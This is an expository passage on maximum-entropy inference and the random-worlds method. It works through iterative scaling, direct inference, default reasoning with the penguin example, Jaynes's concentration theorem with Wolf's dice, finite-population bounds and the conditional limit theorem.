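2. Give each kind a score: 1 for jaundice with hepatitis, 0 for jaundice alone, and 0.8 for neither. The constraint holds exactly when the average score is 0.8. Give each kind a second score equal to one minus the first, whose average should be 0.2.
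3. Divide each target by the current average. The first ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the second is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.
4. Multiply the probability of each kind by both ratios, each raised to the power of the kind's matching score. Jaundice with hepatitis gets the factor 1.33, jaundice alone gets 0.5, and neither gets $1.33^{0.8} \times 0.5^{0.2}$, or 1.10.
5. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to one, and repeat from step 3 until both ratios are close to 1.

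| Round | Share of jaundiced people who have hepatitis | Share of people with jaundice |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 72.7% | 62.6% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 79.2% | 62.3% |
| 4 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

Each round removes roughly two thirds of the remaining error in the hepatitis figure. The distribution starts uniform and each round only multiplies it by powers of the scores, so it has the product form throughout. With $n$ constraints, the method divides the scores by $n$, which makes the steps smaller. Wilhelm notes that gradient methods, which follow the slope of the dual function, have run faster in experiments.

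### When there are too many kinds

The dual has only one unknown per constraint, but $Z$ is a sum over all kinds. Twenty properties give about a million kinds and thirty give about a billion, so summing the terms one by one soon becomes impractical.

No shortcut can work in every case unless some counting problems thought to be hard are in fact easy. Suppose the information consists only of logical facts, such as "every patient has a fever, a rash or a cough". Then $\mu^*$ gives equal probability to every kind that fits these facts, and its entropy is the logarithm of the number of such kinds. Computing that entropy precisely enough would therefore give the number of ways to make a logical formula true, which is a standard counting problem with no known polynomial-time solution. Even checking that at least one kind fits is NP-complete.

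*Entropy, Optimization and Counting* (2013) shows that, given a fast procedure for computing weighted sums such as $Z$, an algorithm can approximate the maximum-entropy distribution by solving the dual with a polynomial number of calls to that procedure. It also shows that a fast method for finding maximum-entropy distributions would yield approximate counts. The running time in the first result increases as the required averages approach the boundary of what is possible, where the factors become very large. *Maximum Entropy Distributions* (2017) removes this dependence by proving that there are always factors with logarithms of polynomial size that come close enough to the optimum, even where the exact factors would be infinite.

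Many practical cases are easier because large numbers of kinds have the same probability. In the product formula, the probability of a kind depends only on whether it satisfies each conditional, violates it, or lies outside its condition. With $n$ conditionals there are at most $3^n$ combinations of these outcomes, which Wilhelm calls *conditional structures*. Two conditionals therefore give at most nine groups of kinds, even with thirty properties, and computing $Z$ requires only the size of each group.

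In an example from Wilhelm's paper on arithmetic constraints, a shareholder expects a dividend with probability 0.8 if profits are high, and expects expenses to stay under a limit with probability 0.9. The company's income is certain to reach ten million dollars. Of the 20 kinds of situation, 14 have positive probability, but they share only six different values. When expenses stay under the limit, a situation has probability 0.166 if profits are high and the company pays a dividend, 0.042 if profits are high and it doesn't, and 0.126 if profits are not high. Up to rounding, these are in the ratio $4^{0.2}$ to $4^{-0.8}$ to 1, as in the jaundice example, because the conditional has probability 0.8 in both examples. The probability of a dividend is 0.63.

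Grouping matters even more when the constraints involve relations, such as "people whose friends smoke usually smoke too". Kinds no longer describe everything relevant, so Wilhelm maximizes the entropy of a distribution over whole worlds with a fixed number of individuals. A conditional with probability 0.8 means that the expected number of cases where it applies and holds is 0.8 times the expected number where it applies. Like Gibbs's canonical ensemble, this fixes averages, not the exact proportions in each world. Wilhelm proves that if all the conditionals concern properties of single individuals, the answers are the same as for a population of one, so the calculation again needs only the kinds.

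With relations, the number of worlds grows exponentially with the population, but the number of groups can grow much more slowly. In a population of 100, two properties alone give about $10^{60}$ worlds, but a single conditional that applies to individuals one at a time gives at most 5,151 groups. Wilhelm's *condensed iterative scaling* updates only the factors. A separate counting procedure computes the sums over worlds and is designed to find the size of each group without listing its members.

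The speed of that procedure depends on the language of the constraints. Earlier work showed that for one description logic, a restricted language for describing classes and relations, the time needed is polynomial in the size of the population. *Maximum Entropy Reasoning via Model Counting in (Description) Logics that Count* (2025) extends this result to two languages that can also express numerical conditions, such as "has at least three infected contacts". Polynomial growth is guaranteed only as the number of individuals increases, so a long list of properties can still make the calculation slow.

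## From most worlds to a belief about one individual

The count concerns whole populations, but the doctor wants a probability for Eric. Grove and colleagues connect the two through a series of short results. They first hold the tolerances fixed and show that almost all worlds that fit the constraints have nearly the same proportions, so a reasoner can treat those proportions as known. "Eric" is equally likely to refer to anyone who matches what the doctor knows about him, so the doctor's degree of belief that Eric has some property equals the proportion of those people who have it. Finally, they let the tolerances shrink to zero.

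### Almost all worlds lie near the maximum

Fixed tolerances widen the solution set slightly but keep the constraints linear, so a single vector $v^\tau$ in the set has the greatest entropy. A tolerance of 0.01 allows between 79% and 81% of jaundiced people to have hepatitis. Entropy is highest at the most even split allowed, so $v^\tau$ has 79% of jaundiced people with hepatitis and 62.6% of the population with jaundice.

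Removing the interior of a small ball around $v^\tau$ from the solution set leaves a closed set, so entropy has a maximum $H_2$ there. Since $v^\tau$ is the only maximum on the full solution set, $H_2 < H(v^\tau)$. Let $H_1$ be a number strictly between $H_2$ and $H(v^\tau)$. For every large enough $N$, some fitting world has a proportion vector inside the ball with entropy above $H_1$. By the earlier comparison of exponentials with polynomials, the share of fitting worlds outside the ball tends to zero as $N$ grows, however small the ball is. This is Theorem 3.13 of Grove and colleagues.

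The information may include a fact about Eric, such as that he has jaundice. A world with twice as many jaundiced people then counts twice as much, because "Eric" can refer to twice as many people. In the population of ten, this raises the average share of jaundiced people from 0.517 to 0.533. The extra weight is at most a factor of $N$, which grows more slowly than the exponential.

### Treating a near-certainty as known

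Let $\theta$ be a statement that is true in every world inside the ball, such as "between 62% and 63% of people have jaundice". The share of fitting worlds where $\theta$ holds tends to 1, so the degree of belief in $\theta$ is 1 (Corollary 3.14). The doctor's facts still don't imply $\theta$, because it is false in some fitting worlds.

Adding $\theta$ to the information then changes no other belief (Theorem 3.16). To see why, take any statement $\varphi$ and divide the fitting worlds into those where $\theta$ is true and those where it is false:

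$$\Pr(\varphi) = \Pr(\varphi \mid \theta)\Pr(\theta) + \Pr(\varphi \mid \text{not } \theta)\Pr(\text{not } \theta).$$

Each probability here is a share of fitting worlds. As $N$ grows, $\Pr(\theta)$ tends to 1, so the first product approaches $\Pr(\varphi \mid \theta)$. The second product is at most $\Pr(\text{not } \theta)$, which tends to 0.

The equation also bounds the error in a finite population. If $\theta$ holds in 99% of the fitting worlds, adding $\theta$ to the information changes the belief in $\varphi$ by at most 0.01.

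### Direct inference

Suppose all the doctor knows about Eric is that he belongs to a group $C$, and the rest of the information doesn't mention him. Take a fitting world where $C$ has 500 members, 400 of whom have the property $B$. If we move the name "Eric" to any other member of $C$ and change nothing else, we get another fitting world, because the rest of the information still holds.

The fitting worlds therefore fall into families whose members differ only in who Eric is. The family in this example has 500 worlds, and Eric has $B$ in 400 of them, or 80%. If the proportion of $B$ among members of $C$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in every fitting world, then the share of worlds in which Eric has $B$ lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in each family, and so across all the fitting worlds. Grove and colleagues state this result as Theorem 4.1 and credit it to Bacchus and colleagues.

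The argument relies on symmetry. The numbers 1 to $N$ are arbitrary labels, so swapping the labels of two members of $C$ turns one fitting world into another. The argument holds without taking a limit, for any $N$ for which a fitting world exists. If exactly 80% of jaundiced people have hepatitis, the degree of belief that Eric, who is jaundiced, has it is 0.8, even in a population of ten.

Philosophers used direct inference long before anyone derived it from counting. Bacchus and colleagues trace the approach to Hans Reichenbach, who in 1949 advised using the narrowest class for which suitable statistics exist. Suppose 80% of jaundiced patients have hepatitis, but 30% of jaundiced children do. If Eric is a jaundiced child, Reichenbach's advice gives a probability of 0.3 that Eric has hepatitis. Reassigning the name "Eric" gives the same answer, because it can go only to jaundiced children.

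If the doctor has no separate figure for children, Reichenbach's advice is to use the 80% figure for jaundiced patients in general. Counting gives the same answer: in almost all worlds, close to 80% of jaundiced children have hepatitis, because the maximum-entropy distribution makes being a child independent of the disease. The advice doesn't help if nobody has examined Eric and the doctor wants to know whether he has jaundice. The only class available is then the whole population, and the doctor has no figure for how common jaundice is in it, but concentration supplies one.

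### Letting the tolerances shrink

At a fixed tolerance, the degree of belief that Eric has $B$, given that he has $C$, is the conditional probability $v^\tau(B \mid C)$. To finish the proof, we need $v^\tau$ to approach $\mu^*$ as the tolerance shrinks. In the jaundice example, it does:

| Tolerance | Hepatitis among the jaundiced | Belief that an unexamined Eric has jaundice | Belief that he has hepatitis |
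|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 75% | 0.637 | 0.478 |
| 0.01 | 79% | 0.626 | 0.494 |
| 0.001 | 79.9% | 0.623 | 0.498 |
| Limit | 80% | 0.623 | 0.498 |

To prove this for linear constraints in general, suppose that $v^\tau$ stayed at least a fixed distance from $\mu^*$ along some sequence of shrinking tolerances. Proportion vectors form a closed and bounded set, so a subsequence of these vectors would converge to some vector $u$ different from $\mu^*$.

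- The vector $u$ satisfies the original constraints, because each $v^\tau$ misses them by an amount that tends to zero.
- It has at least as much entropy as $\mu^*$. The distribution $\mu^*$ meets the constraints exactly, so it also meets them within any tolerance, and $v^\tau$ therefore has at least as much entropy as $\mu^*$ at every stage.

But $\mu^*$ is the only exact solution with that much entropy, so no such $u$ exists. Proposition 4.6 of Grove and colleagues covers a wider range of constraints, although convergence fails for some nonlinear ones.

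Since $\mu^*(C)$ is positive, the ratio $v^\tau(B \mid C)$ tends to $\mu^*(B \mid C)$, which completes the proof.

The result extends to several people. Two names that do not appear in the information refer to the same individual in one of every $N$ worlds, so in the limit they refer to different people. The belief that two unexamined patients both have jaundice is therefore $0.623^2$, or about 0.39.

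### A one-property example

Grove and colleagues illustrate the chain with a single property $P$ and a single fact, that at most about 30% of individuals have $P$. We want to find the degree of belief that an individual $c$ has $P$.

1. With a tolerance $\tau$ below 0.2, the share with $P$ can be anything up to $0.3 + \tau$. Entropy rises towards an even split, so its maximum is at $0.3 + \tau$.
2. Choose any small $\epsilon$. In the limit, the belief that the share lies within $\epsilon$ of $0.3 + \tau$ is 1.
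3. We can add this statement to the information without changing the belief about $c$.
4. By direct inference, the belief that $c$ has $P$ lies within $\epsilon$ of $0.3 + \tau$. This is true for every $\epsilon$, so the belief is exactly $0.3 + \tau$.
5. As $\tau$ shrinks to zero, the belief tends to 0.3.

A direct count supports this result. If at most 30% of the population may have $P$, with no tolerance, the belief that a given individual has $P$ is 0.261 in a population of ten, 0.293 in 100 and 0.299 in 1,000. The belief approaches the top of the allowed range because far more worlds have a share near 30% than near 10%.

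### Why the population must grow first

If the tolerances shrink to zero while $N$ is still finite, only the worlds that match every figure exactly remain. Grove and colleagues point out that we "would gain nothing" from approximate equality then. In the jaundice example, the order of the two limits doesn't change the answer, since every population can have a multiple of five jaundiced people. But with exactly 25% for blue eyes, the belief is undefined for three out of four population sizes, so it has no limit as $N$ grows.

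The order matters most for rules with exceptions. Suppose we know that nearly all birds fly. In a population of $N$ animals, a single flightless bird makes up at least $1/N$ of the birds. So once the tolerance is below $1/N$, "nearly all birds fly" means that every bird flies. If we then learn that a bird called Tweety can't fly, no world fits what we know.

If the population grows to infinity before the tolerance shrinks to 0, a tolerance of 0.01 allows one exception among 100 birds and 10,000 among a million. Almost all worlds then contain some exceptions. In an example from Grove and colleagues, the only information is that approximately 0% of individuals have $P$. The degree of belief that a named individual has $P$ is 0, but the degree of belief that somebody has it is 1, because only one assignment of kinds gives $P$ to nobody. If the tolerance shrank to 0 first, the degree of belief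 that somebody has $P$ would be 0.

Lotteries raise the same issue. From "ticket holders typically don't win", we want to conclude that a particular ticket holder won't win, but not that nobody will. Bacchus and colleagues note that in many systems for reasoning with such rules, reaching the first conclusion about every ticket holder logically entails the second. The random-worlds method avoids this problem.

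### The jaundice example in small populations

Counting worlds also gives degrees of belief when $N$ is small and the theorem doesn't yet apply. By direct inference, the belief that an unexamined Eric has jaundice is the average share of jaundiced people over all the fitting worlds. With the world counts found earlier for a population of ten, the belief is

$$\frac{1 \times 0 + 1{,}260 \times 0.5 + 45 \times 1}{1 + 1{,}260 + 45} = \frac{675}{1{,}306} \approx 0.517.$$

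The same calculation for larger populations, with the 80% taken as exact, gives:

| Population | Belief that Eric has jaundice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.517 |
| 20 | 0.613 |
| 50 | 0.619 |
| Limit | 0.623 |

The figure for ten people is low mainly because the share can only be 0, 50% or 100%, and 50% is much closer to the maximum than the other two. A population of 20 also allows 75%, which raises the average almost to the limit.

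Someone who knows that the population has exactly ten members should use 0.517. Grove and colleagues agree that the finite count is more reasonable when the population size and the tolerances are known. They recommend the limit when these are unknown, which is the usual case, and say it is typically a very good approximation even for moderately large populations.

### Matching the constraints to real worlds

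So far we have assumed that for every large $N$ some fitting world has a proportion vector close to $v^\tau$. Proving this is the hardest part of the proof. The vectors in the solution set can have any real numbers as entries that satisfy the written constraints, but the proportions in a world of size $N$ must be multiples of $1/N$. Every fitting world satisfies the written constraints, but we also need fitting worlds to come arbitrarily close to every vector in the solution set.

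Rounding $v^\tau$ to the nearest multiples can fail because $v^\tau$ is often on the edge of the solution set. With a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 people, $v^\tau$ corresponds to 494.3 people with both conditions, 131.4 with jaundice alone and 374.3 with neither. Grove and colleagues round up every entry except the largest, which they adjust to keep the total the same. This gives 493, 132 and 375, so 78.9% of jaundiced people have hepatitis, just below the permitted minimum of 79%.

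This is easy to fix because the constraints are linear. Under $\mu^*$, exactly 80% of the jaundiced have hepatitis, which is well inside the permitted range. The solution set is convex, so it contains the whole line segment from $v^\tau$ to $\mu^*$, and every point after $v^\tau$ is strictly inside the permitted range. Halfway along, the rounded counts are 496, 128 and 376, and 79.5% of the jaundiced have hepatitis. As $N$ grows, rounding errors shrink, so we can choose a point to round that is closer and closer to $v^\tau$. The same method works for any list of linear constraints in which every group we condition on has positive probability under $\mu^*$. It also works for universal statements, because a kind with share zero still has share zero after rounding.

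Grove and colleagues also allow curved constraints, such as approximate independence, for which a straight line may leave the solution set. At some tolerances, a curved constraint could have a solution with no others nearby, which rounding would always miss. They rule this out for all sufficiently small tolerances with the *curve selection lemma* from algebraic geometry. For any boundary point of a set defined by polynomial conditions, the lemma gives a well-behaved curve that ends at that point and otherwise lies inside the set.

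### Two earlier versions

Paris and Vencovská proved the link between counting and entropy for a more limited language in *On the applicability of maximum entropy to inexact reasoning*. In that language, one can't state that two properties are independent or refer to a named individual such as Eric. Grove and colleagues include what is known about a named individual in the information itself, so they need the steps about names.

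Shastri's version comes from work on *semantic networks*, diagrams that link each category to more general ones, such as canary to bird and bird to animal. A program can use these links to infer a canary's properties from those of birds. Shastri and Feldman (1985), in *Evidential Reasoning in Semantic Networks*, had already applied maximum entropy to this task, including cases with exceptions or conflicting parent categories. They wanted inference to be fast as well as sound, and a highly parallel network could answer such questions in time proportional to the depth of the hierarchy.

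The versions also differ in how they treat approximation. Paris and Vencovská use a formal notion of approximation that differs in its details from that of Grove and colleagues, who describe no counterpart in Shastri's work. A proof that treats percentages as exact has to account for population sizes at which no world satisfies them.

### Rules with exceptions

Everyday knowledge often takes the form of *default rules*, such as "birds typically fly", which hold unless we learn otherwise. If we read this rule as "approximately 100% of birds fly", with tolerance $\epsilon$, then at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of birds don't fly.

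Goldszmidt, Morris and Pearl, in *A Maximum Entropy Approach to Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, used the same reading without counting worlds. For each $\epsilon$, they took the maximum-entropy distribution in which every rule holds with probability at least $1 - \epsilon$. They accepted a new rule, "$A$s are typically $B$s", if the probability of $B$ given $A$ tends to 1 as $\epsilon$ shrinks. An earlier approach required this of every distribution that fits the rules. With that requirement, one can't conclude that green birds fly from the rule that birds typically fly, since the rules allow green birds to be unusual. Under maximum entropy, one can, because a colour that no rule mentions doesn't change the probability that a bird flies.

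The product formula for $\mu^*$ simplifies when $\epsilon$ is small. A rule's factor tends to 1 for kinds that obey it and is proportional to a power of $\epsilon$ for kinds that break it. The larger the sum of the exponents for the rules a kind breaks, the rarer the kind is.

Goldszmidt and colleagues work through four rules: birds fly, birds have wings, penguins are birds, and penguins don't fly. A winged, flying bird that isn't a penguin breaks none of them, so the penalty for breaking "birds fly" or "birds have wings" is 1. Even the most normal penguin breaks "birds fly" and so has a penalty of 1. A flying penguin must be rarer by another factor of $\epsilon$, so the penalty for breaking "penguins don't fly" is 2. The penalty for breaking "penguins are birds" is also 2, for the same reason.

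| Penguin | Rules broken | Order of size |
|---|---|---|
| Flightless bird with wings | Birds fly | $\epsilon$ |
| Flightless bird without wings | Birds fly, birds have wings | $\epsilon^2$ |
| Flying bird with wings | Penguins don't fly | $\epsilon^2$ |
| Flightless non-bird, with or without wings | Penguins are birds | $\epsilon^2$ |

Almost all penguins are therefore flightless birds with wings. Although they are exceptional in not flying, they still inherit other typical properties of birds, which does not follow from the earlier approach. Solving the constraints to leading order puts the share of penguins without wings at about $1.5\epsilon$.

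Penguins without wings are a harder case, because those that are birds and those that are not become rare at the same rate. Goldszmidt and colleagues call it "ambiguous" whether such a penguin is a bird, since neither answer has a probability that tends to 1. The constraints still determine the probability that it is a bird, which tends to 2/3.

Grove and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.15) that counting worlds leads to the same accepted rules, provided that all the rules share one tolerance. The main theorem can't be used for penguins because their share of the population tends to zero with $\epsilon$, which makes $\mu^*(\text{penguin}) = 0$. But the share is positive at each fixed tolerance, so we can let the population grow, use direct inference to find the belief that a penguin called Tweety has wings, and only then let the tolerance shrink.

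Goldszmidt and colleagues' procedure for finding the costs is guaranteed to work only if each rule can be broken without breaking any other. Bourne and Parsons later extended the approach to a wider range of rules in *Extending the Maximum Entropy Approach*.

Goldszmidt and colleagues consider the main weakness of their method to be that it neglects causes. They cite the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a person. Loaded guns typically stay loaded and living people typically stay alive, but being shot with a loaded gun kills. Most people conclude that the victim dies. But the facts are also consistent with the gun becoming unloaded during the wait, and maximum entropy does not give the causal rule priority. Grove and colleagues accept that the same criticism applies to random worlds.

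## How fast the worlds concentrate as their size grows

The bounds used so far guarantee concentration only in very large populations, but the worlds actually concentrate in much smaller ones. The physicist E. T. Jaynes found a sharper result, which gives the entropy of a typical world for a given large $N$.

### Jaynes's concentration theorem

Suppose that $m$ linear equations restrict the shares of $K$ kinds, and let $H^*$ be the greatest entropy they allow. Pick a world at random from those with $N$ individuals that satisfy the equations exactly, and let $H$ be the entropy of its proportion vector. For large $N$,

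$$2N(H^* - H) \;\sim\; \chi^2_{K-m-1},$$

approximately. The symbol on the right stands for the *chi-square distribution* with $K-m-1$ degrees of freedom. With $d$ degrees of freedom, it is the distribution of a sum of $d$ squares, each of an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Its average is $d$, so the average shortfall in entropy is about $d/(2N)$.

The degrees of freedom count the directions in which the shares can still vary. There are $K$ shares. Requiring them to sum to one removes one direction, and each equation removes another unless it follows from the others. In the jaundice example, we first drop the kind "hepatitis alone", whose share must be zero. Three kinds and one equation remain, which leaves one degree of freedom, the share of people with jaundice.

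A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom is below 3.84 with probability 95%. If exactly 80% of jaundiced people have hepatitis, this gives the following ranges:

| Population | Shortfall in entropy, 95% of worlds | Share with jaundice, 95% of worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | below 0.0019 | 59.3% to 65.3% |
| 10,000 | below 0.00019 | 61.3% to 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | below 0.0000019 | 62.2% to 62.4% |

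The entropy shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, but the range of shares shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$. With a hundred times as many people, the shortfall is a hundred times smaller and the range of shares is ten times narrower.

Rau (2008), in *Statistical Mechanics in a Nutshell*, derives the theorem from the shape of the entropy function near its maximum. We have already seen that the shortfall of any solution $u$ equals the relative entropy $D(u \,\|\, \mu^*)$. Close to $\mu^*$ this is nearly quadratic:

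$$2N(H^* - H) \;\approx\; \sum_i \frac{(N_i - N\mu^*_i)^2}{N\mu^*_i}.$$

We write $r^2$ for the left-hand side, so $r$ is the distance from the maximum in suitably scaled coordinates. The number of worlds with a given vector is nearly proportional to $e^{NH}$, and therefore to $e^{-r^2/2}$, which is a bell curve in $K-m-1$ dimensions. To find how many worlds lie at distance $r$, we multiply this by the number of vectors in a thin shell of that radius, which grows as $r^{K-m-2}$. The result is the chi-square distribution for $r^2$. The square-root factors from Stirling's formula hardly change near the maximum, so they cancel. *Entropy-based Characterization of Modeling Constraints* (2022) gives a similar proof.

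The sum on the right is Pearson's chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of how far observed counts are from expected ones. Jaynes (1989) says in *Concentration of Distributions at Entropy Maxima*, written in 1979, that he noticed the connection "quite by accident". While rechecking old dice calculations, he saw that $N$ times the entropy difference was always half of chi-squared.

### A die that averages 4.5

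Jaynes often used the example of a die whose throws average 4.5 spots instead of the usual 3.5. Here the faces are the kinds, and a world is a sequence of $N$ throws. Grünwald (2008), in *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game*, gives the maximum-entropy probabilities that Jaynes calculated:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

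Each face is about 1.45 times as probable as the one before. The entropy is 1.6136, compared with $\ln 6 \approx 1.792$ for a fair die.

With six kinds and one equation there are four degrees of freedom. The share of sequences whose entropy falls short by more than $\Delta$ is then approximately

$$(1 + N\Delta)\,e^{-N\Delta},$$

which equals 5% when $N\Delta = 4.74$. For 1,000 throws, $\Delta$ is 0.0047, so 95% of the sequences that average 4.5 have entropy between 1.609 and 1.614. Only about one in 10,000 has entropy below 1.602.

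The narrow band makes the frequencies look more certain than they are. By the same approximation, 95% of the sequences contain between 327 and 368 sixes, within about 6% of the expected 347.

*Combinatorial Information Theory* points out that larger departures are extremely rare when $N$ is near 1,000. At that size, an entropy difference of 0.05 contributes a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$.

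Which sequences dominate depends on the constraints we include, so rare sequences can become relevant when the information changes. A sequence of 500 fours and 500 fives also averages 4.5, but its entropy is only 0.693. Grünwald considers what happens if we learn that fours and fives each make up half the throws. This rules out the vast majority of the sequences that satisfied the average constraint, and the new maximum-entropy distribution gives those two faces probability one half each.

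### Wolf's dice

Rudolph Wolf, a nineteenth-century Swiss astronomer, recorded 20,000 throws of a pair of dice. Jaynes used the results for one of them to show how constraints could represent physical defects. Rau reports the analysis, from which we can compare Wolf's counts with two maximum-entropy distributions:

| Face | Wolf's count | No constraints | Two constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,246 | 3,333 | 3,287 |
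| 2 | 3,449 | 3,333 | 3,393 |
| 3 | 2,897 | 3,333 | 2,823 |
| 4 | 2,841 | 3,333 | 2,915 |
| 5 | 3,635 | 3,333 | 3,731 |
| 6 | 3,932 | 3,333 | 3,852 |

If the die were perfect, no constraint would be needed, and $2N(H^*-H)$ would follow a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a mean of 5. Wolf's data give 270.8. Pearson's formula gives nearly the same value, 271.0, which illustrates the agreement that Jaynes noticed. A perfect die would produce an entropy shortfall this large with probability of about $10^{-56}$, so Wolf's die was not perfect.

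Jaynes then proposed two defects. The maker had hollowed out the spots, which removed more ivory from the faces with more spots and shifted the centre of gravity. This would change the average number of spots thrown, which was 3.598 in Wolf's data. The maker might also have cut one dimension of the cube slightly too long. Because 3 and 4 had low counts, Jaynes suspected that this dimension ran between those two faces, and he used their combined frequency as the second constraint.

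With these two constraints, $2N(H^*-H)$ drops from 271 to 9.4, so the two defects explain most of the unevenness. But with the three remaining degrees of freedom, a value at least this large has a probability of about 2.5%, so the fit still fails the usual 5% test. Rau suggests that the die may have had another very small imperfection.

Jaynes meant the example to show how maximum entropy can guide an investigation. If the data differ too much from the prediction, some constraint is missing, and the investigator looks for another cause. Jaynes chose the second constraint after seeing which faces were rare, which gave it an advantage in this test. The test was possible because Wolf had complete counts, whereas the doctor has no patient counts to check the predicted share with jaundice.

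### What the limit leaves out

Jaynes's theorem gives an approximation but not the size of its error at a particular $N$. It also requires the constraints to hold exactly, which is impossible at many population sizes, as with the doctor's percentages. For example, an odd number of throws can't average 4.5.

The chi-square formula also fails when the entropy maximum lies on the boundary of an inequality constraint. Suppose at most 30% of 1,000 individuals have a property $P$. Entropy is still rising when the share reaches 30%, so the shortfall from maximum entropy is proportional to the distance from that limit rather than to its square. In about 97% of the allowed worlds, between 297 and 300 individuals have $P$.

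A fixed tolerance has the same effect, because it turns an equation into an interval. A bound for practical use has to allow for this effect.

### Bounds for a given population

Oikonomou and Grünwald replace the limit with explicit guarantees that use three tolerances:

- $\delta$ is the permitted relative error in the constraints.
- $\vartheta$ is the permitted distance from the maximum-entropy distribution.
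- $\varepsilon$ is the share of fitting worlds that may lie further away than $\vartheta$.

Given $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and $\vartheta$, the theorems give a threshold for $N$ above which at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the worlds that fit the constraints to within $\delta$ have proportions within $\vartheta$ of $\mu^*$. The distance is between the proportion vectors themselves, for example the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. This avoids relying on an entropy band, whose narrowness can be misleading.

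The example of five balls in three bins shows what the tolerances $\vartheta$ and $\varepsilon$ mean. With no constraints, $\mu^*$ is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). The six most even vectors, which cover 62% of the assignments, all lie within 0.533 of $\mu^*$. Extending the distance to 0.67 adds vectors such as (3/5, 2/5, 0) and raises the share to 86%. So with $\vartheta = 0.67$, $\varepsilon$ can be as small as 0.14 even for five balls.

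The constraint tolerance must not be too large relative to $\vartheta$. Suppose the doctor allows the hepatitis figure to be anywhere from 75% to 85%. As the population grows, the worlds concentrate near the distribution with 75%, which is 0.069 from $\mu^*$. If $\vartheta$ is 0.05, the share of worlds within that distance of $\mu^*$ tends to zero, so no population is large enough for the guarantee to hold. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the worlds concentrate only 0.014 from $\mu^*$, so the guarantee is possible.

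How large must $N$ be? A simple bound follows from the method of types. For exactly 80%, at most $N/5 + 1$ proportion vectors satisfy the constraint. A standard inequality, due to Pinsker, says that any of them further than $\vartheta$ from $\mu^*$ has an entropy shortfall of at least $\vartheta^2/2$. Combining this with the textbook bounds on the number of worlds per vector, and ignoring a tiny rounding error, we find that the share of worlds outside the permitted distance is at most

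$$\left(\frac{N}{5} + 1\right)(N+1)^3\, e^{-N\vartheta^2/2}.$$

We can compare the population this requires with the one suggested by Jaynes's approximation, if 95% of worlds must lie within the distance:

| Permitted error in the share with jaundice | $\vartheta$ | $N$ from the chi-square approximation | $N$ from the simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 0.10 | 360 | 7,400 |
| 2.5 percentage points | 0.05 | 1,400 | 35,000 |
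| 1 percentage point | 0.02 | 9,000 | 256,000 |

The simple bound requires 20 to 30 times as many people as the approximation, but it is guaranteed to hold. Oikonomou and Grünwald use bounds of this type as a reference point and prove much tighter ones. Even the tighter bounds generally require far more individuals than kinds, which is a serious restriction because each new property doubles the number of kinds.

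A second group of their theorems removes that restriction if all the constraints are equations. These theorems depend on the number of equations instead of the number of kinds. They use a version of the central limit theorem with an explicit error term, which has a large constant. In Oikonomou and Grünwald's estimate of how often draws from $\mu^*$ satisfy a single equation, the error term is 115 times a quantity based on third moments, divided by $\sqrt N$. If that quantity is about 1, the estimate is uninformative until $N$ exceeds 13,000. For a small number of kinds, the first group of theorems is usually much better.

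### One draw out of many

Concentration describes the proportions in a whole population, while a closely related result, the *conditional limit theorem*, describes one member of it. In *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, Van Campenhout and Cover (1981) studied how the probabilities for the first of $N$ independent draws from a known distribution change when we learn the average of all $N$.

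For a fair die and an average of 4.5, we can find the answer in small cases by counting sequences. With four throws, 80 sequences add up to 18, and 25 of them start with a six.

| First throw | 2 throws | 4 throws | 10 throws | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.075 | 0.077 | 0.079 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.176 | 0.165 |
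| 5 | 0.250 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.240 |
| 6 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.334 | 0.347 |

Ten throws already bring every probability to within 0.014 of the limit.

Van Campenhout and Cover prove convergence by *tilting* the die. Tilting multiplies the probability of each face by 1.45 for every spot on it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. This changes the probabilities of all sequences with the same total by the same factor, so conditioning on the total gives the same answer as before. But the tilted die has an average of 4.5, so learning that many throws averaged 4.5 barely changes the probabilities for the first throw. They stay close to the tilted probabilities, which are the maximum-entropy ones.

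The argument also works if the original die is loaded. If its faces have probabilities $q_i$, the first draw follows the distribution $u$ that minimizes the relative entropy $D(u \,\|\, q)$ among all distributions with the observed average. When every $q_i$ equals $1/K$, this is again the maximum-entropy distribution.

If we draw each of $N$ individuals' kinds uniformly and independently from $K$ kinds, every assignment has probability $K^{-N}$. Conditioning on the constraints removes the assignments that don't fit and leaves the rest equally probable, so this gives the same probabilities as counting the worlds that satisfy the constraints. Since the individuals are interchangeable, the probability that the first one belongs to a given kind equals the degree of belief that Eric, an individual we haven't examined, belongs to it.

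Unequal starting probabilities can change the answer a lot. Suppose each patient independently has a 5% chance of jaundice with hepatitis, a 5% chance of jaundice alone and a 90% chance of neither. If we then learn that exactly 80% of the jaundiced patients have hepatitis, the probability that Eric has jaundice falls from 10% to 8.4%. If the three outcomes had started with equal probabilities, it would be 62.3%.

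Conditioning on an exact average can go wrong when the possible values don't have a common spacing. Van Campenhout and Cover give the example of draws that can be 0, $\pi$ or 5. If the average is exactly $\pi$, every draw must be $\pi$, whatever the original probabilities, because no combination that includes a 0 or a 5 gives that average.

Conditioning on an interval avoids this problem. Van Campenhout and Cover describe a result Lanford proved in 1973 for averages known only to lie between two bounds. If the original average is inside the interval, the information has no effect in the limit. Otherwise the distribution tilts until its average reaches the nearer end, as with the interval constraints on the doctor's information. Csiszár extended the conditional limit theorem in 1984 to a much wider class of convex constraints.

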